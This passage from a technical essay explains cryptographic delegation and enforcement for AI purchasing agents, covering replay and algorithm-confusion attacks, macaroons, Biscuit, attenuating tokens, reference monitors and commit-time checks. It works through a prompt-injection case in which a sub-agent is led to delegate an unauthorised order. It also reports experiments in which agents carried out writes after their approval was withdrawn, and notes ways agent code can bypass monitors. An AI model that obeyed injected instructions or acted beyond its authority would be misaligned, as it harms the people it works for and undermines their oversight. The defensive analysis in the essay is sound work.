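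An attacker can also make proofs in advance. RFC 9449 gives the example of a bank employee who makes proofs with future dates on a bank computer, then copies them to another machine to use later, beyond the bank's controls. An attacker who briefly controls the agent's machine could do the same. The server can defend against this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that it supplies. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest a similar method, in which the service sends the agent a random string to sign. Both methods show that the sender can use the key at the time of the request, though they can require an extra exchange of messages. Niyikiza's proof has no field for a value from the server, but each proof is valid for only one envelope and one exact set of arguments, so proofs made in advance stop working when the envelope expires.

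### The same order twice

In a replay attack, a thief captures a complete request and sends it again unchanged. The signatures are still valid, the arguments match and the key is the right one.

The timestamp limits how long a captured proof can be used. Niyikiza recommends accepting a proof only if its time is within 30 seconds of the enforcement point's clock in either direction, so it works for up to about 60 seconds. That is good enough for a free price lookup, since a thief who replays the proof only gets the same price again. In the procurement job, lookups count towards the limit of 100 paid calls, so replaying them does some harm.

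For orders, 60 seconds is far too long. Suppose the agent has spent 330 dollars after buying the toner, and then orders a box of pens from Birch for 40 dollars, bringing the total to 370. A thief who replays the request can get three more boxes accepted, because they raise the total only to 490 dollars and the ceiling is 500. The company pays 120 dollars for the unwanted pens, even though every order was within its limits.

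The remedy is to record every proof number and refuse any that has appeared before. Niyikiza requires this for payments, deletions and other actions that nobody can undo. The record stays small because the enforcement point can delete a number once the timestamp check would reject the proof anyway. Kodathala allows a longer window of 300 seconds by default, which is safe because the gateway also stores the number of every message it accepts. The gateway looks up and records the number in one indivisible step, because otherwise two copies arriving together could both pass the lookup before either was recorded.

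A unique number prevents replay only if someone keeps a record of the numbers already used. *Agent Control Protocol* includes a 128-bit random number in each token but does not count it as protection against replay. The record also has to cover every server that might accept the proof. If Birch runs four servers with separate records, a thief can use the same proof once on each. Naming the audience in the proof prevents its use at a different company, but Birch's own servers still need to share their records.

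Legitimate retries need separate treatment. Suppose the agent sends the toner order and the connection drops before the reply arrives. If the agent resends the same proof, the enforcement point refuses it as a replay, but if it makes a new proof, Alder sees a new order and may ship the toner twice. The order therefore needs its own reference number, which stays the same across retries so that Alder can recognise the repeat. Niyikiza recommends this kind of safeguard for high-value operations.

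### Letting the sender choose the algorithm

Niyikiza's envelopes begin with a header that names the signature algorithm. The sender writes that header, and carelessly written software uses whatever algorithm it names. In the simplest attack, the sender sets the algorithm to "none" and leaves out the signature.

A cleverer attack, known as algorithm confusion, exploits the difference between public-key signatures and HMAC. Suppose the manager signs with RSA, another public-key scheme, and Alder's enforcement point has the manager's RSA public key. An attacker writes an envelope for 20,000 dollars and sets the header to HMAC. Because the RSA key is public, the attacker can use it as the secret to compute an HMAC for the envelope. A badly written enforcement point follows the header, runs the HMAC check with the only key it has for the manager, and gets a match.

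To prevent forgery, Niyikiza has the enforcement point keep its own list of permitted algorithms, reject "none", and check that the algorithm in the header fits the type of key. It repeats these checks for the proof and for each envelope in a chain, because a forger needs only one weak signature. The list must exclude HMAC, because a shared secret cannot show which holder is making the request.

### Taking an envelope back

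The finance manager learns at noon on the first day that the agent is ordering nonsense, but the envelope is valid until nine the next morning. If Alder checks envelopes offline, using only the manager's public key, it will accept orders for another 21 hours. Subramanian and Sengupta call revocation in this setting "extremely hard or even impossible". The configuration file handles this better because the manager can change a number and the gateway applies it to the next order.

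Niyikiza relies mainly on expiry and leaves the revocation of individual envelopes to other specifications. The envelope that starts a job should last as long as the job, and one for a single tool call only as long as that call. With one-hour envelopes, the manager's problem at noon would be over by one o'clock. But signing 24 envelopes a day by hand is tedious, and a company that automates the signing has to put the key on a server that is always running, where an attacker is more likely to reach it.

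Alder could instead ask a status service whether the envelope has been revoked. Zhou's verifier does this as a separate step after checking the signatures, and Subramanian and Sengupta think the extra delay is usually worth it because networks are so widely available. For a toner order, they are surely right. Alder then needs a rule for when it gets no answer. If it refuses the order, a fault in the status service stops all purchasing. If it accepts, anyone who can block the connection can keep using an envelope that the manager has withdrawn. A supplier that gets no answer could sensibly refuse orders but still respond to price lookups.

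If a thief steals the manager's signing key, withdrawing individual envelopes won't stop the thief, who can sign new ones. The company has to replace the trust anchor at every enforcement point. Niyikiza advises building enforcement points to accept several trust anchors at once, so that the company can start using the new key before it removes the old one.

### How long the algorithms will last

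All of this assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of the country's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes the agency's reference to recent discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued the same day with seven other companies, supports a faster move.

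Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They report no immediate threat to the public and no effect on NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

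The joint statement does not show whether Ed25519 is broken. Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. A company that followed his advice would replace Ed25519, but the joint statement does not confirm his assumption.

Envelopes are less vulnerable than encrypted messages to an attacker who breaks the cryptography later. The attacker can record an encrypted message today and read it years later, but a forged copy of yesterday's envelope is useless because it has expired. The danger is that the trust anchor may stay in use for years, and anyone who could work out the private key from it could sign new envelopes.

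NIST's main post-quantum signature scheme is ML-DSA, which comes in three strengths. Its signatures and keys are much larger than those of Ed25519. The procurement envelope allows two levels of delegation, so a request from the last sub-agent could carry a chain of three envelopes, each with its own signature and its holder's public key. In bytes, the cost is:

| Scheme | One signature | One public key | Three signatures | Three signatures and three keys |
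| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ed25519 | 64 | 32 | 192 | 288 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 1,312 | 7,260 | 11,196 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 1,952 | 9,927 | 15,783 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 2,592 | 13,881 | 21,657 |

The proof of possession adds one more signature, and encoding the bytes as text makes everything at least a third larger. Many web servers accept only 4 to 8 kilobytes in a request's header, where programs usually put their tokens. Three ML-DSA-44 signatures alone would exceed that, at about 9,700 bytes after encoding. Niyikiza already recommends sending chains in the request's body, because even with Ed25519 a chain of two envelopes is often too big for the header. The suggested maximum for a whole chain is 256 kilobytes, so the size of ML-DSA signatures is inconvenient but doesn't prevent their use.

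Support is a bigger problem. Every algorithm on Niyikiza's recommended list uses RSA or elliptic curves, although the draft allows others, so a company that wants ML-DSA has to arrange it with each supplier. It also shouldn't treat any replacement as permanent. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a different post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was at risk. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, accordingly stresses being able to swap algorithms rather than relying on any one of them.

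During a swap, enforcement points have to accept both the old and new algorithms, and a forger will pick whichever is weaker. ML-DSA protects the company only once the last enforcement point stops accepting the old key.

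## How can an agent pass on part of its authority without enlarging it?

Restocking an office involves several smaller jobs, and the orchestrator may start a sub-agent for each. One reads suppliers' web pages to compare prices, and another places orders with Birch. Giving each one the finance manager's envelope and the agent's private key is the easiest way to equip them, but the sub-agent that reads web pages could then place a 200-dollar order when it only needs to look up prices. That sub-agent is also the most likely to encounter a hidden instruction.

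The manager cannot sign a narrower envelope every time the orchestrator starts a sub-agent, but a server could. Under an OAuth standard called Token Exchange, an agent sends its token to an authorization server and asks for one with less authority. Niyikiza objects that every delegation then needs a round trip to the server and cannot happen while the server is down. The new token can name the agents earlier in the chain, but Asor (2026) points out in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* that the standard treats those names as history for auditors. Alder could not tell from the token whether each step had narrowed the authority, so it would have to trust the server.

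A server has the advantage that it can refuse further delegation as soon as the manager withdraws the agent's authority. Asor regards the online and offline approaches as two halves of one design, and considers most of the offline machinery redundant if a server takes part in every hop. The offline designs are for cases where a server can't do so. They let the agent itself derive an envelope that grants the same authority as its own or less, which is known as attenuation. They must also prevent the agent from granting more.

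### Intersecting certificates

*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) describes certificates that grant permissions directly to cryptographic keys. Most certificates of the time tied a key to a person's name, and a service then had to look up what that person could do. In SPKI the key itself is the "principal", the party that holds authority, and its owner can sign another certificate that passes on all or part of that authority.

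Each certificate reduces to five items: an issuer I, a subject S (the key that receives the authority), a yes-or-no permission to delegate D, the authority A and the validity period V. Two certificates combine as follows:

(I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁) + (I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂) → (I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂)

The rule applies only if the recipient of the first certificate signed the second (S₁ = I₂) and D₁ permits delegation. Suppose the manager lets the agent's key order up to 200 dollars' worth of goods from Alder or Birch until nine tomorrow morning. The agent then signs a certificate that lets a sub-agent order up to 5,000 dollars' worth from Birch for a week. The sub-agent gets only the intersection of the two, which is up to 200 dollars' worth from Birch until nine tomorrow morning.

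Because D is only a yes or a no, the manager could not stop delegation after two levels. SPKI also never caught on widely. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) write in *Macaroons* that cloud services had made little use of such flexible public-key systems, possibly because of the overhead of the cryptography, the coordination they needed or their complexity.

### Macaroons

Birgisson and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted something as cheap and simple as a web cookie. A macaroon is a token with a list of restrictions, called caveats, and it relies on HMAC, the keyed hash, in place of public-key signatures. The service that will receive the requests also issues the token, so in the office example Alder would create it and not the finance manager. Alder keeps a secret key K, gives the macaroon an identifier and computes a chain of values:

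```
sig_0 = HMAC(K, id)
sig_1 = HMAC(sig_0, caveat_1)
sig_2 = HMAC(sig_1, caveat_2)
...
sig_i = HMAC(sig_(i-1), caveat_i)
```

Each value is the key for computing the next, and the macaroon carries only the last one. Say the procurement agent holds a macaroon with the caveat "amount ≤ 200" and the value sig_1. To delegate to a sub-agent, it adds the caveat "amount ≤ 60" and computes sig_2 from sig_1. It hands over the identifier, both caveats and sig_2, but not sig_1. The agent can do this without knowing K or contacting Alder. When an order arrives, Alder recomputes the whole chain from K and compares the result with the value it received. Then it checks that the order satisfies every caveat.

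The sub-agent could try to restore the 200-dollar limit. If it deletes the second caveat, it has to present sig_1, which it never received. It can't compute sig_1 from sig_2, because sig_1 was the key used to produce sig_2 and HMAC doesn't reveal its key. If it edits the caveat to read 600, the value Alder recomputes won't match sig_2. If it adds "amount ≤ 5,000", the macaroon is valid, but the order still has to satisfy "amount ≤ 60" as well.

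A caveat can also require evidence from someone else, a feature Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation. The agent could add a caveat requiring each order to include a fresh proof from the company's approval service. Alder would then insist on the proof without needing to know how the company approves purchases.

The drawback of using HMAC is that anyone who can check a macaroon can also forge one. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, and they outline a public-key variant. In the basic design, anyone who copies a macaroon can also use it. To limit this, Madden (2018), in *Non-bearer macaroons*, suggested adding a final caveat just before sending, with a hash of the request and a timestamp. An intercepted macaroon then works only for that request and only for a short time.

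### Biscuit

Biscuit also lets holders add restrictions to a token, but it uses public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can check the token. A Biscuit token is a series of signed blocks. The manager's block contains the original limits and the public key of a temporary key pair, whose private key comes with the token. To restrict the token, the agent adds a block containing the public key of a new pair, signs the block with the private key it received, and passes on only the new private key. The sub-agent can add its own blocks but can't remove the agent's, because that would require the private key the agent withheld.

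The restrictions are written in Datalog, a language of facts and logical rules. The enforcement point supplies facts about the request, such as the amount, and every block's checks must succeed. A 60-dollar limit looks like this:

```
check if amount($a), $a <= 60
```

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents an identity protocol for agents built on Biscuit. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and verification took less than a millisecond even at a depth of five. Prakash thinks Biscuit has the best existing token format but notes that it doesn't define how to establish an agent's identity or how to send a token over MCP. Two companies that both adopt Biscuit may therefore still be unable to accept each other's tokens. Niyikiza objects that Biscuit requires a logic engine at every enforcement point.

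SPKI, macaroons and Biscuit all apply every restriction in the chain, much as MAPL combines policies, so a looser limit cannot override a stricter one. But a sub-agent's own restrictions are not enough to determine what it may do.

### Six rules for a chain

Niyikiza's Attenuating Authorization Tokens (AATs) take the opposite approach. Each envelope sets out its holder's permissions in full, and the enforcement point compares it with its parent, the envelope from which the holder above derived it. If C(T) is the set of all tool calls, with their arguments, that envelope T permits, the aim is:

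C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

Authority can then stay the same or shrink at each step, a property called monotonic narrowing. The enforcement point receives the whole chain and checks six rules, which Niyikiza calls invariants:

| Invariant | What must hold |
| --- | --- |
| I1: delegation authority | The parent's holder signed the child |
| I2: depth | The child is exactly one level below its parent and within the maximum depth, which a child may lower but not raise |
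| I3: lifetime | The child expires no later than its parent and has no earlier issue date |
| I4: capability | The parent permits every tool call that the child permits |
| I5: linkage | The child contains a hash of its parent |
| I6: proof of possession | The sender controls the key of the last holder in the chain |

Suppose the procurement agent derives an envelope for a sub-agent that buys from Birch. While browsing Birch's catalogue, this buyer meets a hidden instruction to start a helper and have it order 150 dollars' worth of luxury paper. The module that holds the buyer's key does as the model asks and signs an envelope for the helper. Birch's enforcement point receives three envelopes:

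| | Procurement agent | Birch buyer | Helper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed by | Finance manager | Procurement agent | Birch buyer |
| Tools | Look up prices, place orders, cancel orders | Place orders | Place orders |
| Suppliers | Alder, Birch | Birch | Birch |
| Single order, in dollars | 1 to 200 | 1 to 60 | **1 to 150** |
| Expires | 8 December, 09:00 | 7 December, 17:00 | 7 December, 16:00 |
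| Depth (maximum 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The enforcement point works down the chain:

1. It checks the manager's signature with the trust anchor.
2. It takes the procurement agent's public key from the manager's envelope and uses it to check the signature on the buyer's envelope.
3. It compares the terms of those two envelopes. The buyer has fewer tools, one of the two suppliers, a lower limit and an earlier expiry, so this step passes.
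4. It takes the buyer's public key from the buyer's envelope and checks the helper's envelope. The signature is valid, because the buyer's module really did sign it.
5. It compares the helper's terms with the buyer's. The supplier, expiry and depth all pass, but 150 is more than 60, so it refuses the order.

The helper's limit is below the manager's 200 dollars, so a check against the manager's envelope alone would have allowed the order. Niyikiza's rules also reject the whole chain, so the helper couldn't use it even for a 20-dollar order. With a macaroon, the 150-dollar caveat would have had no effect, and the same 20-dollar order would have passed. If the buyer had given the helper a limit of 40 dollars, the chain would have been valid, but the helper couldn't have delegated further because it is at the maximum depth.

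Birch can read all three envelopes because AATs are signed but not encrypted. It learns that the company also buys from Alder and is prepared to spend up to 200 dollars on an order, information that a supplier might well find useful.

### Deciding whether a limit is narrower

A child's constraint is narrow enough if every value it accepts would also satisfy the parent's. Code can't try every possible value, so Niyikiza gives a test for each type of constraint:

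| Parent's constraint | A child may have |
| --- | --- |
| One exact value | The same value |
| A range | A range inside it, or one number from it |
| A list of allowed values | A shorter list, or one value from it |
| A list of excluded values | The same exclusions or more |
| Any value | Any constraint |
| Several conditions that must all hold | The same conditions or tighter ones, and extra conditions |
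| Several alternatives | Fewer or tighter alternatives |

The enforcement point must reject any pairing that the rules don't list. For example, if the manager allows Alder and Birch, a child can't have the constraint "any supplier except Birch", which sounds narrower but would let in Corvid Wholesale. This policy also rejects some harmless envelopes. A child that may order for exactly 50 or 100 dollars is within a range of 1 to 200, but the chain fails because the rules have no test for a list under a range. Wrongly refusing a limit does less harm than wrongly accepting one, which defeats the purpose of the chain, because an agent can usually rewrite a refused limit.

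If the parent constrains any of a tool's arguments, the child must constrain exactly the same ones. For example, if the parent lists only a supplier and an amount, it doesn't permit an order with a delivery address, so a child that added a rule about the address would allow orders the parent doesn't. A manager who wants sub-agents to be able to restrict the address has to include that argument from the start, with any value allowed.

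Niyikiza leaves it to extensions to define approval rules and how those rules survive delegation. In the office envelope, a person has to approve each cancellation. If the agent passed on the cancellation tool without that condition, the sub-agent would have more authority than the agent, and the six rules alone wouldn't prevent this. The rules also don't divide a budget, so several sub-agents can each stay within the agent's limits and together spend more than 500 dollars.

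I4 is also the newest part of the design. Niyikiza describes the other rules as resting on well-established techniques, and warns that an enforcement point that skips I4 does nothing to contain a compromised sub-agent. In the June draft, formal verification of the narrowing tests was still in progress. Alloy, a tool that searches exhaustively for counterexamples up to a chosen size, had found none with up to eight constraints and eight values. That search would catch most simple mistakes in the logic but doesn't prove the rules for larger cases. For numerical constraints, Niyikiza was using Z3, a program that can prove such rules in general.

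Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, publishes the reference implementation. Comments in its test code describe each test as matching a theorem "proven" in the Alloy or Z3 files. "Proven" is too strong for a bounded search, and the tests show only that the code agrees with the models on the cases they try. Niyikiza posted the first version of the draft in March 2026 and the second on 15 June. The IETF's status page still listed the second version as the latest in October, and that version is due to expire on 17 December.

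### A child with the wrong parent

The parent hash in I5 prevents an attack that the other five rules would not stop. Suppose the manager signs two envelopes with the same suppliers and order limits for the same agent key, one for restocking the office and one for a staff party. The agent derives a child from the restocking envelope. The manager then cancels the restocking job, and suppliers stop accepting its envelope.

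Without a parent hash, the sub-agent could present its child envelope together with the party envelope. The agent's key is the same in the restocking and party envelopes, so the child's signature would check out, and its depth, expiry and limits would all fit. The sub-agent would keep buying for a cancelled job, and the records would show its orders as party supplies. Niyikiza calls this grant-context substitution. The parent hash prevents this because it covers the exact signed bytes of the restocking envelope and so wouldn't match the party envelope. The attack wouldn't let the sub-agent exceed its own limits, but it would break the link to the job the manager approved and to any cancellation or approval attached to that job.

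Asor's draft, from September 2026, uses the same parent hash and is meant to converge with Niyikiza's. It adds a way to withdraw an envelope along with everything derived from it, and permits the post-quantum signature scheme ML-DSA. Unlike Niyikiza's draft, it lets a child add constraints that its parent lacks. Both drafts have a `del_max_depth` field, but it limits the number of delegations in Niyikiza's and the number of envelopes in Asor's. A value of 2 therefore allows the chain of three envelopes above under Niyikiza's rules, but only two envelopes under Asor's.

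### The parent stays valid

Niyikiza announced the June draft on the IETF's OAuth mailing list, and Madden (2026) replied the same day, asking why it didn't simply use macaroons. He also pointed out that it lacked a property of macaroons he calls backtracking resistance. When an agent adds a caveat to a macaroon, a new signature replaces the old one, so the recipient can't recover the broader version. With AATs, the parent token stays valid, and the sub-agent has a copy because it needs the whole chain to make a request. Madden asked what would stop a sub-agent from presenting the parent.

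Niyikiza (2026) says that AATs are meant to cross organisational boundaries, where the enforcement point often belongs to someone other than the issuer and shouldn't need a shared secret. A parent envelope deliberately remains valid after others are derived from it, because an orchestrator may derive envelopes for several sub-agents and still need its own authority. A sub-agent can't present the parent envelope itself, because it would have to prove possession of the procurement agent's private key, which it doesn't have.

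That answers Madden's question about the sub-agent, but Niyikiza conceded that AATs lack the macaroon property. The difference matters when an agent restricts itself. Before reading an untrusted web page, an agent with a macaroon could add the caveat "price lookups only" and delete the old version. If the page then took over the agent completely, the attacker could use nothing broader than the restricted macaroon. An agent with an AAT would still have the key that makes the parent token usable. It could get much the same protection by deriving an envelope for a fresh key and destroying the old key, provided no copy of the old key survived. Doing so uses up one level of delegation.

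Niyikiza promised to add the comparison to the draft. Madden had also recommended looking at SPKI, and Niyikiza agreed that there was overlap. Macaroons have practical problems too. Madden (2024) says in a talk that they have no standard and that the library most people treat as one is "quirky". They may still be the simpler choice for a company whose own gateway checks all its sub-agents' calls. The case for AATs is strongest when Alder and Birch do the checking.

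### From proposals to agent software

A month before the first AAT draft, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a similar mechanism, Delegation Capability Tokens, built on macaroons or Biscuit (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026, *Intelligent AI Delegation*). In their example, an agent with access to a Google Drive server passes on a token that only allows reading files in one project's folder. The recipient could restrict the token further before passing it on. The paper offers the tokens as an illustration of what agent protocols could include, and Prakash notes that the researchers published no protocol or implementation.

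Permissions are only one part of their framework. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents that draws on it, lists the others as monitoring, verifiable completion of tasks, and trust and reputation. An attenuated envelope covers none of these. It can limit the Birch buyer to 60 dollars an order, but it can't show that the buyer chooses paper well or that the paper arrived. Niyikiza also warns that a hijacked agent in the middle of a chain can narrow authority in ways that suit an attacker. For example, it might restrict every sub-agent to Birch if Birch is paying for the attack.

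Common agent software doesn't yet narrow authority by default. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model outputs, and derive eight requirements. Among them are that authority narrows at each hop, that a token is useless to anyone who steals it, and that code outside the model makes the decisions. They ran LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, with a script in place of the model, and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three met any of the requirements by default, though none is presented as an authorization system. They judged from its specification that MCP partly met some of the requirements. For example, it ties each token to a particular server but does not narrow authority from one agent to the next.

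They also compared nine existing standards and technologies and found that no standard combines narrowing, binding to the recipient, short lifetimes and outside enforcement at every hop. They do not discuss Niyikiza's proposal, which combines all four but is still a draft.

To fill the gap, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that issues a narrower token for each delegation and checks every tool call. This brings back the central server, which was to be avoided because it adds a network round trip and makes the system depend on one server. On a laptop, issuing a token took about 5.4 microseconds and checking a call about 2.6, so the computation adds very little delay, but those figures leave out the network.

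The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. The forgeries were random or altered tokens, which have practically no chance against HMAC unless the code has a bug, so the large number adds little evidence of security. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. This result is almost built into the simulation, because each task needed only an action or two and the tokens permitted nothing else. Dantuluri and Sundi put less weight on the ratio than on the reach depending on the task and not on the size of the company's systems. A real agent would also have to choose sensibly narrow limits for its sub-agents, and Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet tested the broker with a live model.

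Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. They do report a successful attack, in which someone who can present the victim's identity as well as the stolen token gets everything the token allows.

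## How does the runtime check an action, and in what sense is the check deterministic?

Signatures and narrowing rules limit an agent only if some code applies them to every action before it happens. *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (2026), an IETF draft from August, treats each tool call as a "Candidate Act", which a separate gate must admit before it takes effect. For the 180-dollar toner order, such a check takes seven steps:

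1. Intercept the call. The orchestrator has the model's `place_order` request, but no code has contacted Alder yet.
2. Verify the chain. The enforcement point checks the signatures, the narrowing at each level and the proof of possession.
3. Normalise the arguments. A file name, for example, can be a shortcut to a different file. The enforcement point converts each value to one standard form and uses that form for both the check and the action.
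4. Evaluate the constraints. The enforcement point compares the tool, the supplier and the amount with the limits in the envelope.
5. Consult stored state. This includes the clock, the balance, the proof numbers already used, and any approvals or withdrawals.
6. Permit or refuse. If every test passes, the enforcement point updates the balance and releases the order. If a test fails or cannot finish, it refuses and sends the reason back to the model.
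7. Record the decision, together with the request, the envelope and the state that the enforcement point read.

Step 4 needs only the request and the envelope, so anyone with copies of both can repeat it later. Step 5 depends on records that keep changing, so an auditor can't tell whether a refusal was correct if the log contains only "refused, over budget" and not the balance at the time.

Step 3 matters because the same text can lead to different actions. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists a flaw, since fixed, in the agent product OpenClaw. After a user approved a command by name, the computer would run a different program with that name if the list of folders it searches had changed in the meantime.

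### Where to put the check

The enforcement point can run inside the orchestrator, in a gateway between the orchestrator and the tools, or at the service that performs the action.

| Place | What it can see | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestrator | The tool call and everything the agent has read and done | Code that reaches a tool without going through the check |
| Gateway | Every call sent through it, from all the company's agents | Actions on the agent's own machine, and tools with another route to them |
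| Service | Every request for its own actions, by any route | What the agent has read, and what it does elsewhere |

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) attaches a monitor to the agent software by wrapping the functions that call models and run tools. This lets the monitor track which documents reached the model before the model proposed an email. But if the agent's code opens a raw network connection, it bypasses the wrapped functions and the monitor doesn't detect it.

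A gateway is harder to bypass if it alone holds the suppliers' passwords. It receives only the calls, though, so it can't apply a rule about what the agent has read unless the orchestrator reports that accurately. Alder's own enforcement point can stop any order to Alder, but it can't track what the agent has spent at Birch.

Of the three, only the service can check and act in a single step. Santos-Grueiro tested this with LangChain, a widely used agent framework, and a simulated ticket service. In twelve scripted cases, unmodified LangChain made 14 changes to tickets, eight of them without authority. Santos-Grueiro then added a check inside LangChain, which stopped six attempts, and another at the ticket service, which stopped three more, including one whose approval had been withdrawn after the first check.

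A company could therefore use an early check for rules about the agent's history and leave the final decision to the service. Few suppliers are likely to accept envelopes while the formats are still drafts, so for now a gateway is probably the most practical place to enforce the finance manager's limits.

### The reference monitor

These requirements are much older than AI agents. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user is allowed to do. The mechanism that does this has to meet three requirements:

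- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it. This is the condition called complete mediation.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson thought no commercial system of the time qualified. One Honeywell operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and it suspended some of its own checks while working on a user's behalf. Trying to break into a system was no substitute for analyzing it, because if the testers failed to get in, the most anyone could conclude was that "the security state of the system is unknown".

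A check inside the orchestrator can't easily meet the first and third requirements. It often shares a process with the agent framework and its plug-ins, any of which might be able to change it, and together they contain too much code to analyse. It also gives no protection if an attacker takes over the orchestrator. A separate gateway can be much smaller. The decision module in Santos-Grueiro's system has 227 lines, although the code that supplies its evidence and the database that carries out the write must also work correctly.

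### Rules that a monitor cannot enforce

Even a perfect monitor can enforce only some kinds of rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done in other circumstances.

Let τ be a run of the agent so far, meaning a finite sequence of actions, and let P(τ) mean that the run obeys the rule. Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce the rule only if it meets three conditions:

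- P judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If P(τ) is false, P is also false for every continuation of τ. Nothing the agent does later can make up for a violation.
- If a run breaks the rule, some finite first part of the run already breaks it.

A rule of this kind is called a safety property. It requires that some bad thing never happens.

The rule that an agent may read sensitive data or publish externally, but not both, is a safety property. Separate fields in an envelope could not express it, but a monitor with three states can:

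| State | Agent tries to read sensitive data | Agent tries to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither yet | Permit, move to "has read" | Permit, move to "has published" |
| Has read | Permit | Refuse |
| Has published | Refuse | Permit |

This works only if the monitor recognises every way of reading and publishing. Discussing a similar rule, Schneider warns that some ways of sending a message may be buried deep inside a system.

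Suppose the finance manager wants the agent to report every order it places. No monitor of this kind can enforce that, because the agent could always report later, so there is no definite moment when it breaks the rule. The enforcement point could refuse all other actions until the report arrives, but the agent could stop working and never send it. For the same reason, an envelope can prevent a bad purchase but can't guarantee that the office gets restocked.

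A deadline of one hour would make the rule a safety property, because the violation would happen at a definite time. The monitor still couldn't enforce the rule, because it can't stop the clock. Basin (2012) later refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. "Report each order before placing the next one" is enforceable because the monitor can refuse the next order. The manager could also have ordinary code send the report after each purchase, so that reporting doesn't depend on the agent.

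Information leaks fail the first condition. A published text reveals a secret if a different secret would have led to a different text, and a single run can't show that. Monitors therefore have to enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on publishing after any sensitive read, which also blocks harmless texts.

### What "deterministic" means

A check is deterministic if its decision is a function of three inputs:

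decision = f(request, envelope, state)

If all three are the same, the decision is the same. "State" must cover everything else the code reads, including the time, the balance, the list of withdrawn envelopes, the trust anchors and the version of the rules. If the enforcement point queries a status service about withdrawals and gets no response, the lack of a response is also part of the state.

The enforcement point can therefore allow an order and refuse an identical one later the same day. A 180-dollar toner order passes when the agent has spent 150 dollars. An identical order an hour later would bring the total from 330 to 510 dollars, so the enforcement point refuses it. If two 100-dollar orders arrive together when 170 dollars remain, only one can pass, and a few milliseconds of network delay may determine which.

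A language model that reviews actions doesn't meet the definition of a deterministic check. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) ran the model-based reviewer from the coding tool Claude Code on recordings of agents at work, and the reviewer sometimes gave different verdicts on the same recording.

A deterministic check doesn't make the agent predictable. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, a service refused to publish software because someone had silently withdrawn the approval. The instructions named a separately approved test site as an alternative. In 12 such runs with three leading models, the agent published to the test site 11 times and gave up once, and the rules allowed both outcomes.

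If the rules are wrong, a deterministic check makes the same mistake every time. Palumbo and colleagues let users write a policy in ordinary English, which a language model translates into formal rules. They acknowledge that the model may leave out a condition or invent one, so someone has to validate the rules before use.

The inputs may also be unreliable. The model writes `amount=180`, but that causes no problem because the order goes out for exactly the amount that the enforcement point checked. An argument such as `reason="urgent"`, however, describes the situation, and the order goes out whether or not the description is true. A rule that allows larger orders when the reason is "urgent" would be deterministic but still leave the decision to the model. So would a rule that relies on a summary written by a model. Palumbo and colleagues also allow a rule to call a classifier, a program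 that sorts text into categories. If the classifier's answer changes, the verdict can change too.

### Between the check and the effect

A correct decision can be out of date by the time the action happens. Suppose an agent prepares a software release, and a person approves it but then withdraws the approval. The files and the destination haven't changed, so a service that checks only for the right version of the files will publish the release anyway.

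Santos-Grueiro proposed commit-time authorization for such cases in July 2026. At the moment the service makes an effect permanent, it must confirm that the exact action is still authorised.

Telling the agent about the change helps but isn't enough. Santos-Grueiro ran simulated tasks in which someone withdrew an approval or changed another condition partway through. When nobody told the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, those numbers fell to one and zero. Two smaller models still completed the task without authority in 10 and 15 runs despite the notice. Many of these cases occurred because the smallest model had sent the write before the notice could reach it.

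Sometimes the model cannot respond to a change because it happens after the model has requested an action. LangChain can pause a tool call until a person approves it, but then runs the call without rechecking the data or the approval. In a test with five models, the owner of a ticket changed something after the model had requested a write. Unmodified LangChain carried out 28 unauthorised writes in 23 runs. With the added check, it refused all 28 in the matching runs.

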